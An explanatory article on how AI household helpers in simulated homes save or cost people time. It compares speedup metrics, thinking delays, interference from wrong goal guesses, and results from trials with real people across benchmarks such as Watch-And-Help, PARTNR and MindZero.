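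A real person would often keep working while Bob thinks. The third row assumes that Bob contributes at the same rate as before, but only during the two-thirds of the time when he isn't thinking. Alice still finishes sooner than she would alone, but Bob saves her 14 seconds rather than the 20 implied by the step count. How much a slow helper affects her finishing time therefore depends on whether she has to wait for him.

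The last row uses a formula from Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*. If a robot thinks about its next action while carrying out the current one, each stage takes as long as the slower of the two activities. Only Bob's first four seconds of thinking then delay the chore:

`4 + 9 × 8 + 8 = 84 seconds`

In the researchers' tests on simulated kitchen tasks, about two-thirds of the thinking time overlapped with actions in this way, but the system completed only 10% of the tasks. Planning ahead is also risky because, as Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026) point out in *AgenticCache*, the situation may change before the robot can use the plan. For example, Bob might decide to fetch a plate, but Alice may have picked it up by the time he gets there.

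Giving Bob a faster model won't necessarily shorten the chore either. In *The Speedup Paradox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate a robot's total time by multiplying the number of rounds of thinking and acting by the time per round. Methods that speed up the thinking can make the robot's movements less accurate, so it needs more rounds. In three of the four simulated set-ups they highlight, a mild speed-up shortened the whole task but a stronger one cancelled the gain. In the fourth, every setting was slower overall than the original model. Still, long reasoning is often unnecessary. *DIRECT* (2026) compared two versions of a small model on embodied planning and found that the version without extended reasoning did at least as well on 44% of tasks, with less than 2% of the delay.

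### When the clock keeps running

Some researchers now keep the simulation running while the model thinks. Zheng and colleagues convert each second of thinking into 30 frames of simulation, during which the agent stands still and, in the fire scenes, the fire spreads. When the simulation paused for thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77% of the value of the objects in these scenes, more than any other agent in the comparison. When the simulation kept running, it saved 10%. A simple rule-based agent that decides almost instantly saved 33% with the pause and 35% without it.

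Most chores, unlike a fire, can wait ten seconds, so a slow household helper is more likely to waste time than to make the task impossible. But slow thinking can also cause harm that success rate misses. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that guided an agent through simulated city streets. The agents reached their destinations in 91.3% of episodes when the world paused while they thought and 94.1% when it didn't, yet collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per episode. About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the agent was thinking, which is impossible when the world is paused. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the lack of pauses may not explain the whole increase.

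Researchers can avoid the gap between steps and seconds by fixing the length of a step. In a cooking game for people and AI partners, *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) sets each step to 0.25 seconds of real time. A partner that thinks for four seconds therefore uses 16 steps, and the delay appears in the score.

Zhang and colleagues deal with delay by leaving slow reasoning methods out of their assistance tests because, they say, a helper has to decide in real time. They also report how much computation each helper used. But in their human trial they calculate speedup from steps, so it doesn't show how long participants waited.

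### Comparing scores from different papers

Two papers can use the same formula and benchmark name but have different solo baselines. This may be true of the online benchmark, which was fully visible to both agents in 2023 but is partially observable according to Zhang and colleagues. Alice's solo run takes longer when she has to search for the plates.

Suppose Bob saves her 20 steps whether or not she has to search for objects. If she needs 60 steps alone in the fully visible home, the speedup is 60/40 − 1, or 0.5. If searching raises her solo time to 100 steps, the speedup is 100/80 − 1, or 0.25. But the speedup could also be higher when she has to search, because a helper that finds hidden objects may save her far more than 20 steps.

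It isn't clear how much the two versions differ. In the 2026 paper, a sample prompt for the model that infers the person's goal lists what is inside the fridge and cabinets, even in other rooms. That part of the helper seems to have a full view of the home, so the partial view may apply only to the person or to the program that plans the helper's actions.

The test sets differ too. The 2023 paper uses 100 test episodes covering five kinds of chore, in two apartments the helper never saw in training. Zhang and colleagues use 16 episodes covering four kinds. They state that they trained and tested in different apartments, but their appendix lists one apartment under both. Their best helper reached a speedup of 0.191 with a simulated person, while a helper with full knowledge of the goal reached 1.29 in the 2023 paper. The ratio of the two, about 15%, can't be read as the share of possible help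 their helper gave, because they report no result for a goal-knowing helper on their own 16 episodes.

Wall-clock scores are also hard to compare because they depend on the computer as well as the helper. In *HiMe* (2026), the median planning call took 38.6 seconds with GPT-4o on a remote server, but 6 to 7 seconds with two smaller models on local machines. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the model from its hardware by advancing a simulated clock one second for every 64 tokens (short pieces of text) the model generates. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the benchmark's web and game tasks with the world paused, 30% with the token-based clock and 14% in real time. The token-based clock allows a fairer comparison between models, but only the real-time test includes the delay that a user of that system would experience.

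## How does a helper slow a person down?

A negative speedup means that Bob has added more steps to Alice's work than he has saved her. Interference is anything the helper does that makes the person spend extra time or work, and a helper with a positive speedup can interfere too. If Bob saves Alice 60 steps by bringing the plates but adds 20 by getting in her way, she finishes 40 steps sooner, and the score doesn't show the 20 he added.

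### Where the steps go

Bob most obviously slows Alice down when he has the wrong goal and undoes her work. Suppose she has put a plate on the table and Bob, who thinks she is loading the dishwasher, moves the plate into it. If the dishwasher is five meters away, getting the plate back takes her 13 steps, the same as fetching it from a closed cabinet at that distance. Alone she sets the table in 120 steps, so she can lose 130 before she reaches the limit of 250. Ten of these detours would bring her to the limit, and an eleventh would make her fail.

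Duplicated work is less harmful. If Alice walks five meters to a cabinet for the last fork and Bob takes it just before she arrives, she may waste ten steps there and back. The fork still reaches the table, so she isn't necessarily slower than she would be alone, but she could have used those steps to fetch a wine glass. When Bob knows the true goal, Puig and colleagues avoid some of this waste by removing the condition Alice is about to work on from his to-do list.

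Bob can also get in Alice's way. If he stands in the kitchen doorway for four steps while she waits with a plate, the plate arrives four steps late. In Watch-And-Help, Bob's planner decides which object to move next but doesn't plan his exact route around Alice's. This makes planning much easier, but it means he can't predict her path and sometimes blocks it.

Bob can slow Alice down by moving an object, even if she never sees him do it. Suppose she remembers a wine glass on the kitchen counter, but Bob has since put it in a cabinet. She walks to the counter, finds nothing and searches three cabinets, each two meters further on. Each cabinet takes two steps to reach, one to open and one to close, so the search takes 12 steps. Puig and colleagues call this kind of mistake a false belief. It can happen even when Bob has the right goal, for example if Alice goes looking for a glass he is already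 carrying to the table.

A helper that guesses the goal can also act on its guess too early. If Bob sees Alice pick up a plate and immediately starts filling the dishwasher, she may have to empty it again. In our earlier example, this mistake delayed her finish from step 120 to step 200. When Zhang and colleagues made their helper work from a single guess instead of several, its speedup with a simulated person fell from 0.191 to 0.103.

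But changing his mind too often is no better. If Bob walks five meters towards the plates, then turns round and walks five meters back towards the glasses, he has used ten steps and moved nothing. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a simple grid world where the helper had to bring colored blocks together. With GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash guessing the goal, the helper changed direction so often that it never picked up a block before the task ended. The person did no better or worse than when working alone.

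Alice also loses time answering Bob's questions and fixing his mistakes. If each answer takes her three steps and he asks about all six objects, she loses 18 steps. If he leaves a plate on a coffee table eight meters from the dinner table, she needs 18 steps to fetch it, five more than if it were still in its cabinet. If she has to wait while he thinks, as with the slow language models described earlier, she loses time that a step count doesn't record.

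### A capable planner with the wrong goal

Puig and colleagues tested a helper, Bob, who was good at chores but wrong about which one to do. They gave his planner a random goal instead of the one he had inferred from watching Alice. He could still search rooms, open cabinets and deliver objects, but he frequently undid the simulated Alice's work. Their goals conflicted in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of those where she was putting away groceries or preparing a meal.

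The researchers don't explain why these two chores were worse, but the goals suggest a reason. Cupcakes, apples and juice go in the fridge in one chore, on the dinner table in another and on the coffee table in a third. Plates, forks and glasses go only on the dinner table or in the dishwasher. A helper with a random goal is therefore more likely to misplace Alice's food than her plates.

Some conflicts lasted until the step limit, like the struggle over a single wine glass described earlier. The programs that play Alice and Bob both plan again at every step. Alice's program sends her to fetch the glass whenever it leaves the table, because one of her goal conditions no longer holds, and Bob's program likewise sends him to fetch it whenever it leaves the dishwasher. Bob settled on his idea of her goal before the episode began, so nothing she does can change it. Real people escaped the loop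 by leaving the disputed glass until last. Puig and colleagues also suggest that if Alice takes the glass back out of the dishwasher, Bob should treat the correction as evidence that he has misunderstood her.

They also tested a Bob who chose a random action at every step. Alice's results with him did not differ significantly from her results alone (p = 0.17, meaning that if he had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six). This result is much milder than that of constant undoing, though it doesn't prove that he was harmless.

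Sometimes the random Bob even sped things up, mainly by opening containers. If Bob leaves an empty cabinet open, Alice can rule it out from across the room. If the cabinet is five meters away, she saves five steps of walking, plus one to open it and one to close it.

The fourth and last helper in the comparison had learned both to choose its next task and to carry it out. It chose sensible tasks but usually picked up the right object and then failed to put it where it belonged.

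| Helper | What it aimed for | How well it carried out its plans | Effect on Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the inferred goal | Mostly the right goal | Well | Effective help |
| Planner with a random goal | Often the wrong goal | Well | Often undid her work |
| Fully learned helper | Mostly sensible tasks | Badly | No better than random actions |
| Random actions | Nothing | Badly | No significant difference from working alone |

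A skilled helper with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that acts at random, because the random helper rarely completes any errand, harmful or not. The skilled helper can complete a harmful errand every dozen steps or so, and the person may need just as long to reverse it. Making a helper faster or better at handling objects will increase this harm unless it also gets better at recognizing what the person wants.

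How much a helper slows a person down depends on the task and the planner. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a helper with a random goal caused only a slight slowdown, with a household speedup of −0.022. Their planner, taken from the online version of Watch-And-Help, can put back objects that turn out not to be needed, which may have limited the slowdown.

### Helping people with physical limits

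A wrong guess also does less harm if it doesn't involve the objects the person needs. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with CHAIC, a benchmark in which a helper and a simulated person work together to carry objects to a goal location before time runs out. The simulated people include a child who can't reach above 1.5 meters, a wheelchair user who can be blocked by furniture, and a frail person with a sixth of the usual strength. The helper sees the scene through its own camera and has to work out both what the person wants and what they find difficult.

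The benchmark measures the share of wanted objects that reach the goal location. Its efficiency-improvement score compares this share with and without the helper:

`efficiency improvement = (R_team − R_alone) / max(R_team, R_alone)`

`R_team` is the share delivered with the helper, and `R_alone` is the share the person delivers alone. If the share rises from 25% to 50%, the score is +0.5, and if it falls from 50% to 25%, the score is −0.5. Unlike with speedup, doubling and halving produce scores of equal size and opposite sign. A score of zero again means the helper made no difference.

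Du and colleagues tested several helpers, including a version of Cao and colleagues' Smart Help method, which scored below zero in five of the eight tasks. The table compares this version with Du and colleagues' own helper, which uses the language model GPT-4 and a separate program that recognizes the person's actions.

| Task | Delivered alone | Delivered with Smart Help | Smart Help's score | GPT-4 helper's score |
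|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical limits | 53% | 46% | −0.12 | +0.17 |
| Child, objects high up | 30% | 24% | −0.17 | +0.19 |
| Child, containers high up | 38% | 26% | −0.28 | +0.24 |
| Child, goal location high up | 27% | 31% | +0.01 | +0.23 |
| Wheelchair user, objects on the floor | 51% | 49% | −0.04 | +0.27 |
| Wheelchair user, obstacles between rooms | 8% | 13% | +0.11 | +0.89 |
| Person with a bicycle, shopping | 37% | 32% | −0.13 | +0.33 |
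| Frail person, moving furniture | 17% | 57% | +0.70 | +0.77 |

Some reported scores differ from those calculated from the average shares. For the high goal location, shares of 27% and 31% give +0.13, but the reported score is +0.01. The researchers probably calculated a score for each episode and then averaged them, which can give a different result, as it does for speedup.

The five negative scores may not all reflect real harm, because each task has only 12 test episodes. The standard error of the share delivered when the person works alone is between two and five percentage points. If the results with Smart Help vary about as much, the drop of 12 points with high containers is probably real, but the drop of two points with objects on the floor could easily be chance. Du and colleagues describe their learned helpers as similar to having no helper in most tasks. A simpler learned helper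 scored below zero in six tasks.

Despite these scores, Smart Help might still work in its original setting, where the helper has perfect information about what others are doing. In CHAIC, the helper has to learn from images. Du and colleagues blame the poor results on the difficulty of learning from images and on how slowly their simulator produces training data.

A helper that used GPT-4o to interpret the images scored −0.20 when the child had to put objects somewhere high. It often couldn't tell which objects the child wanted, so it kept following the child around, delivered little and sometimes got in the way. A helper that picked its plans at random scored +0.10 on the same task. The difference is uncertain because each result has a standard error of four or five points, but the explanation is plausible. A helper that watches before it acts should preferably keep some distance from the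 person.

The GPT-4 helper did well despite often carrying the wrong objects. In the task with no physical limits, it scored +0.17 even though the person wanted only 25% of the objects it delivered. In CHAIC, a helper that carries an unwanted object to the goal location mostly wastes its own time. In Watch-And-Help, Bob's wrong guesses often involve the same plates and glasses that Alice is using, so she has to undo his mistakes.

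The person's own ability matters too. The frail person moved only 17% of the furniture alone, and even the helper with random plans raised that to 48%. Someone who can do little alone benefits a lot from help, and a clumsy helper has little progress to disrupt.

### Delay caused by the person's reaction

A delay could also come from how the person responds to having an AI helper at all, not just from what the helper does. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) studied this in a virtual-reality game rather than a household task. Three players steer a spacecraft through a series of rings. One controls its left-right movement, another its up-down movement and the third its speed.

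Ten teams had three participants each. Twelve others had two participants and an expert experimenter, who controlled the speed and spoke through a voice changer. The participants in these twelve teams believed they were working with an advanced AI. They passed through significantly fewer rings than the teams of three participants, although the difference was not significant for the largest, easiest rings.

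Participants who thought they were working with an AI also talked less and pressed their controls more often, even though the expert pressed the speed controls about as often as participants in the same role. Over three sessions they came to trust the supposed AI more, but their teams still did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that these participants disrupted their team's coordination by trying to make up for faults they expected in their teammate.

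If a similar reaction occurs at home, a helper could do everything right and still save less time than it should. Suppose Alice could finish the table in 80 steps with Bob's help, but she doesn't trust him and spends two extra steps checking each of the six objects. She then finishes in 92 steps, and the speedup falls from 0.50 to 0.30. A simulation in which Alice accepts whatever Bob does would not show this loss.

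However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI. The researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases instead of assigning people to them at random. The expert used a monitor while the participants wore headsets, and already knew the game they were learning. An experienced player might control the speed in a way that beginners find hard to follow. The researchers also excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams, mostly because of technical problems, but only one of the 13 teams with the supposed AI.

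A cleaner test would use the same expert with the same equipment every time and tell only half the teams that the teammate was an AI. This study makes it plausible that the person's reaction caused some of the delay, but it can't show how much.

### When to do nothing

Suppose Bob has seen Alice pick up a plate and thinks she is setting the table, though she might be loading the dishwasher. In our earlier example, moving the plates to the right place saved her 40 steps and moving them to the wrong place cost her 80. Assume for simplicity that the same figures apply whichever chore she is doing. If p is the probability that he is right, the expected saving from acting now is:

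`p × 40 − (1 − p) × 80`

This is zero when p is two-thirds. At 50%, Bob costs Alice an average of 20 steps by trying to help, so he should do nothing. More generally, he should act only if p is above:

`loss if wrong / (loss if wrong + gain if right)`

This is a simple case of Horvitz's rule, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, for software that offers help without being asked. Horvitz compares four outcomes, depending on whether the software acts and whether the user wants the service. His example is LookOut, a program that reads a user's email and offers to schedule meetings. It does nothing, asks, or goes ahead, based on the probability that the user wants this.

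Bob has the same choices, and he can also watch a little longer. Suppose that after ten more steps of watching he would know for certain what Alice is doing, but because of the late start he would save 30 steps instead of 40. If he asked her, he would know after three steps.

| What Bob does | Expected saving if he is 50% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts now | −20 | +16 | +34 | +39 |
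| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watches for ten steps, then acts | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Asks, then acts | +37 | +37 | +37 | +37 |

When Bob is 80% sure, acting now is better than never acting but worse than watching first. He would have to be about 92% sure for acting now to be better than watching. Watching is less attractive if Alice's next ten steps are likely to leave him just as unsure. Asking once looks best at almost every level of confidence, but asking about all six objects would take 18 steps and reduce the saving to 22. The calculation also leaves out any annoyance from being asked, which Horvitz counts against asking.

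The online Watch-And-Help helper by Puig and colleagues weighs the expected steps saved against two costs. With the weights they chose, the value of an errand is roughly:

`p × steps saved − Bob's own steps − 5 × extra changes to the home`

Here p is the share of Bob's 20 current guesses about the goal in which the errand is useful. Suppose he could put a plate on the table in 13 steps. If Alice isn't likely to move it soon, the planner sets her time at 100 steps, a saving of 87. If moving one plate counts as one change, the errand has a positive value only when at least five of the 20 guesses include it. Doing nothing has a value of zero, so Bob stays idle if no errand scores higher.

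This threshold is much lower than two-thirds, partly because the formula counts only Bob's own effort and the disturbance to the home, not the steps Alice would lose if he were wrong. The helper still waits, though. In one episode, the person was setting the kitchen table for three, and the helper did nothing until she picked up a fork at step 8. It then went to fetch a plate. At step 10 she walked towards the kitchen table, which showed where the plate should go.

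Bob can also limit the harm of a wrong guess by doing less. When LookOut can't determine a meeting's exact time, it shows the user the most likely week instead of guessing an hour. Similarly, the online helper hands over the plates instead of guessing which table to put them on.

All these calculations depend on Bob's probabilities being right. If he is 95% sure but correct only half the time, he expects to save Alice 34 steps but instead slows her down by 20. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a puzzle in which an assistant had inferred the wrong goal. The assistant failed when it chose the action with the lowest expected cost, but sometimes succeeded when it picked a goal at random, weighted by probability, and pursued it. Picking at random is also risky, because the quickest way to reach one goal can make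 another impossible.

Current models often misjudge when to step in. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested systems that watch videos and decide at each moment whether to respond or stay silent. Even when told what kind of help to give, GPT-6 responded at the wrong time about 2.5 times a minute. If each interruption took three seconds of a person's attention, she would lose an eighth of her time. The researchers' own system reduced the rate to 0.04 a minute. It also had the best timing score, which rewards both responding when needed and staying silent otherwise, but that score was only 42%.

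A helper that stays silent until asked can also slow a person down. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), people who hesitated to ask for help with an assembly task wasted time trying to recover by themselves. Two never finished, and two others finished with a piece missing. With a human assistant, 14 of the 20 participants preferred asking for help to receiving it unprompted, even though they found it difficult to ask.

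## What happened when helpers were tested with real people?

In several trials, real people have replaced the program that plays Alice. Puig and colleagues found in Habitat 3.0 that people needed 19% to 25% fewer steps with a robot than alone, but Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) found in *PARTNR* that they needed 13% to 40% more. In both trials, and in those of Watch-And-Help, its online version and MindZero, the participants sat at a computer and controlled a character in a simulated home.

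### Working around a bad helper

The 2021 trial of Watch-And-Help used 30 tasks, six from each of the five household activities. The twelve people who had a helper completed 90 trials, enough to try each task once with each of three helpers. One helper was the planner with the inferred goal, and another was the planner with a random goal. The third was a hybrid that had learned to choose what to do next and used a planner to carry it out.

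Puig and colleagues report that the helpers ranked in the same order with real people as with the simulated person. They published the speedups as a chart without exact values. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the helper knew about the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it. These ratings agreed with the scores.

Results with real people matched the simulation except with the random-goal helper, where people succeeded more often than the simulated person did. People escaped the endless struggle over a wine glass, described earlier, by leaving the glass until last.

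This trick works partly because the benchmark ends the episode as soon as every object is in place, so the glass has to be on the table for only one step. In a real home, Bob could take it away again while Alice was sitting down to eat. People are clearly better than the program at finding a way to finish, but their higher success rate makes living with such a helper look easier than it would be.

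With the other two helpers, the cumulative rewards of real people and the simulated person did not differ significantly (p = 0.1 for the planner with the inferred goal and 0.62 for the hybrid). Puig and colleagues conclude that working with the simulated person is generally comparable to working with people. That may be too strong for the planner, since a test on 30 tasks can easily miss a moderate difference. Other evidence supports using the simulated person as a stand-in when nobody interferes. People working alone finished only slightly sooner than the simulated person (p = 0.11), and eight observers who watched replays rated people 3.72 out of 5 for human-like behavior and the simulated person 3.38. Neither difference was significant.

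The 2023 trial of the online version was smaller, and none of its ten participants had used the system before. Puig and colleagues compared their helper, which weighs several possible goals, with one that acts on only the most likely goal and one that picks a goal at random. The three helpers again ranked in the same order as in the simulation, and the speedup from Puig and colleagues' helper with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the program (p = 0.40). But this comparison used only ten episodes, and with the same variation, a difference two and a half times as large would still not have been significant.

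### Moving two objects in Habitat 3.0

In the Habitat 3.0 trial, 30 participants did a simple chore, moving two objects to new places. The helper was a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot with an arm. Each person did ten episodes alone and ten with each of two versions of the robot. One version had trained with a single partner that was learning at the same time. The other had trained with three programmed partners, one that moved the first object, one that moved the second, and one that moved both. Puig and colleagues balanced the order of the three conditions across participants.

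| Condition | Average steps (95% confidence interval) | Speedup | Objects moved by the robot | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,253 (1,021 to 1,533) | 0 | None | None |
| Robot trained with one partner | 937 (763 to 1,147) | +0.34 | 36% | 12% |
| Robot trained with three partners | 1,015 (826 to 1,243) | +0.23 | 44% | 13% |

The confidence intervals overlap because people and homes vary a lot. But each person worked in all three conditions, so the researchers could compare each person's results across them, and both savings were highly significant (p < 0.0001). The difference between the two robots was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

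Both robots did much better with people than with simulated partners, most of them new to the robots. With the simulated partners, one robot completed 51% of episodes with a speedup of 0.06, and the other completed 72% with a speedup of 0.02. With people, every episode succeeded. Participants worked out which object the robot was going for and changed their own plans, or moved aside to let it pass. The robot that saved more time in simulation also saved more with people, but both saved far more time with people than the simulation had suggested.

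This trial left out much of what makes household help difficult, because nobody had to search the home or guess a goal. The robot had the coordinates of both objects and of the places where they belonged, and on-screen markers pointed participants towards the objects.

The speedup also does not include collisions, which happened in about one in eight episodes. In a separate simulated test, the researchers removed the robot's basic moves for stepping back and turning. The robot finished sooner because it no longer spent time making way for its partner, but it collided more often. Someone choosing a robot by speedup alone would have picked that version.

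### People were slower with PARTNR's robots

PARTNR, which Meta built on Habitat 3.0, has 100,000 chores described in everyday language and set in 60 simulated houses. A typical chore is to fill two cups in the kitchen and take them to the dining table. Some chores have to happen in a certain order, and some include actions that only the person can do, such as washing a dish or switching on a lamp. The robot gets the same instruction as the person, so unlike Bob, it doesn't have to infer the goal, but the two still have to find the objects.

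Chang and colleagues recruited 129 people with no special expertise. Participants did chores alone or with a robot controlled by either another person or one of two language models. The larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, worked from written instructions. The researchers trained the smaller model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on the larger model's successful runs, and it made decisions 8.6 times faster.

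| Who did the chore | Success rate | Average steps | Speedup | Sub-tasks done by the robot | Wasted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | 0 | None | 9% |
| Two people, one controlling the robot | 93% | 2,370 | +0.29 | 59% | 15% |
| Person and larger model | 91% | 4,268 | −0.29 | 16% | 12% |
| Person and smaller model | 92% | 3,443 | −0.12 | 26% | 13% |

The speedups here are ratios of average step counts, not averages of the speedups on each chore. According to the paper's summary, people with a language-model partner need 1.1 times as many steps as people alone, but that is true only of the smaller model. With the larger one, they needed 1.4 times as many.

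Neither slowdown is likely to be due to chance. If the paper's margins of error are standard errors, the slowdown relative to working alone is about four standard errors with the smaller model and more than ten with the larger one. However, this calculation assumes that all episodes are independent, and many of the episodes must have come from the same people.

The chores also can't be the reason the language models failed to help. Two people finished them 22% sooner than one person alone, even though one of the two was controlling the robot, so a partner in the robot's body could help with these chores.

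Success rates barely changed. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapt to the model's mistakes, whereas the simulated person, also controlled by a language model, can't recover from them. Simulated pairs succeeded in only 73% of episodes. But a single simulated agent also succeeded in 73%, and a single person in 93%, so the gap between people and simulated agents existed even without a robot helper.

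People still finished almost as often as before but took 400 to 1,200 more steps, which is the better evidence that they made up for the robot's faults. Success rate was also unlikely to reveal a problem, because the researchers had removed every chore that nobody completed in six attempts, leaving only chores that a person could complete.

### Where the extra steps went

Wasted actions are those that don't bring the chore closer to completion, such as moving an object nobody needs. Two people working together wasted the largest share of their actions and were still the fastest, so wasted actions don't explain the slowdown. A team can duplicate some work and still be fast if both partners keep busy.

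With the smaller model's robot, it took an average of 2,165 steps before anyone picked up an object, compared with 2,459 for a person alone. If these averages cover the same episodes as the totals, the rest of the chore took 1,278 steps with the robot and only 588 without it. The robot shortened the initial search, but the team lost far more time later.

One possible reason is the rule for ending an episode. In PARTNR's automated tests, an episode normally continues until both agents declare that they are done. If the trial with people used the same rule, a slow robot could have prolonged the episode after the person had finished. Participants may also have waited for the robot to finish what it had started, or checked its work before moving on.

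We can roughly estimate how much time each team lost by assuming that a chore takes only as long as the busier partner's share of the sub-tasks. The smaller model's robot did 26% of them, so the person did the other 74%, which should have taken 74% of the time she needed alone.

| Team | Steps for the busier partner's share | Actual steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1,798 | 2,370 | 572 |
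| Person and smaller model | 2,255 | 3,443 | 1,188 |
| Person and larger model | 2,559 | 4,268 | 1,709 |

Sub-tasks vary in length, and two partners can't always divide a search neatly, so even good partners lose some time. But the person and the larger model lost three times as much time as two people working together.

The time the model takes to choose an action probably accounts for part of this. In simulation the larger model took 3,295 steps and the smaller 3,229, but with people they were 825 steps apart. Chang and colleagues attribute the smaller model's advantage to its quicker decisions, which would matter more beside a person who keeps moving while the robot selects its next action. The two models were also trained on different data, so speed may not be the whole reason. The simulated results alone would have given a developer no reason to expect people to do so much better with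 the smaller model.

The simulated speedup did have the correct sign. One simulated agent took 2,519 steps, while two agents with separate planners took 3,295, a speedup of −0.24. When a single copy of the larger model controlled both agents and had information about what each was doing, the task took 2,298 steps, a speedup of +0.10. The model could divide up the work when it controlled both agents, but had difficulty working with a partner whose plans it couldn't access.

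### Newer models on the same chores

PARTNR's models are now two years old, and later researchers have tested others on its chores, though with simulated partners. In 2025, *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. With separate planners and a partial view of the home, the agents averaged 5,375 steps with GPT-4o and 4,977 with o3-mini, compared with 3,295 for Llama 3.1 70B. Step counts varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 4,105 for GPT-4o and 2,534 for o3-mini.

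Slow reasoning, which the researchers blame for o3-mini's extra steps, can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers and took even longer. When one copy of GPT-4o controlled both agents, they needed only 2,036 steps, so the main problem, as with Llama, seems to be coordination.

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, looked at what two agents need to know about each other. They ran 1,000 PARTNR chores with each of several models, and let the agents share different kinds of information whenever they were in the same room. These are the results for DeepSeek V3.2, which had the highest success rate:

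| What the agents shared | Success rate | Average steps | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 3,857 | 38% |
| A view of what the partner was doing | 83.6% | 3,112 | 28% |
| Knowledge of where objects were | 82.2% | 2,951 | 35% |
| Both | 82.4% | 2,794 | 28% |

An agent that sees its partner carrying a plate doesn't need to look for that plate. If the partner shares the locations of objects, the agent also doesn't need to search rooms the partner has already explored. Together, these two kinds of information shortened the chore by more than a quarter, with almost no change in the success rate.

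Asking the agents to predict their partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and shared information. Without any shared information, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, and its chores took 5,486 steps. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on their predictions too early. For example, a robot that predicts the person will bring the forks may not bring them itself, so if the prediction is wrong, nobody does.

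The robot also tended to finish before the simulated person, even though it did more than half of the sub-tasks in every test. This is probably because only the person can wash or fill things, and someone usually has to move the object first. A real person might have to finish the chore alone while the robot stands idle.

Success rates are higher than in 2024, but we can't tell from these experiments whether a person would now finish sooner with the robot, because Szlatincsán and colleagues compare pairs of agents only with other pairs, not with a single agent, and a language model plays the person throughout.

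### Three ways of guessing the goal

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues again used real people, twelve students at Johns Hopkins University, to test MindZero. In sessions of about an hour, they did four chores alone and with three helpers. The helpers used the same planner and differed only in the model that guessed the person's goal. The first used Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The second used the same model after MindZero's training, which rewards it for guesses that explain what the person has done. The third used Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash.

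| Model that guessed the goal | Speedup with the simulated person | Speedup with real people (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.023 | +0.026 (0.090) |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero training | +0.191 | +0.197 (0.063) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.177 | +0.234 (0.064) |

Results with the simulated person matched those with real people very closely, at least for the two small models. Gemini 3 Flash came second in simulation and first with people, but the difference between it and the trained model was not significant (p = 0.24). The agreement is encouraging, but the simulation covered 16 episodes and the trial with people covered only four chores.

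Averaging ratios did little to inflate these helpers' speedups. The average steps for the four chores add up to 278 for people alone, 276 with the untrained model, 233 with the trained one and 224 with Gemini. These totals give the three helpers speedups of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.24.

The untrained model's average of 0.026 is close to zero because its gains and losses cancelled out. It cut one chore from 70 steps to 56 but lengthened another from 47 to 58, which the researchers calculated as a speedup of −0.185. It also slightly slowed people on the longest chore. Someone using this helper might be grateful for it one evening and annoyed with it the next, and couldn't predict either from the average.

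Zhang and colleagues tested more models with the simulated person. GPT-5.2 reached a speedup of 0.094 and a large version of Qwen3 reached 0.123. In the grid world with the colored blocks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had a speedup of zero because their guesses changed constantly. Two models trained with MindZero reached 0.230 and 0.245 there.

The grid-world comparison was not quite even. The researchers told the trained models that the person always picks up the nearer of the two blocks first, a useful hint the other models did not get. They also made the simulated person pause after every move while carrying a block, which gave a quick helper more time to save. The household results are a better guide to what the training achieved, and in them Gemini came close to the trained model.

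### Why did some robots save time and others cost it?

Suppose Alice works at speed h, the robot works at speed r, and they can divide a chore of size W perfectly. Then:

`time alone = W / h`

`time together = W / (h + r)`

`speedup = (h + r) / h − 1 = r / h`

A robot that works at a third of Alice's pace would give her a speedup of 0.33. The formula can't go below zero, so even a very slow robot would help a little, and any slowdown must come from the time Alice loses dealing with the robot. The trials differ in how much the robot could contribute and how much time was lost dealing with it.

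The Habitat 3.0 task required little coordination. The two objects were in known places, so the person could see which one the robot was heading for and take the other. PARTNR's chores average 4.7 conditions, some of which must be met in order, and the robot has to keep track of what its partner has already done. More conditions give two good partners more work to share, but they also give a robot more chances to repeat work or make mistakes.

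Watch-And-Help and MindZero fall in between. The helper has to guess the goal, but the chores are short and consist almost entirely of moving objects to one place. MindZero's screen also showed participants their progress towards the goal and what the helper was doing, which may have helped them avoid duplicated work, much as seeing the partner helped the agents in the tests by Szlatincsán and colleagues.

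The trials also counted time differently. PARTNR's results suggest that its step count rose while the robot's model was running, which would worsen a slow model's score. MindZero's step count leaves out any time people spent waiting. The trained model saved people an average of 11 steps per chore, so if each step takes a second, 11 seconds of waiting per chore would cancel the gain. Some of the difference between a speedup of −0.12 in one trial and +0.20 in another could therefore come from whether the researchers counted waiting time.

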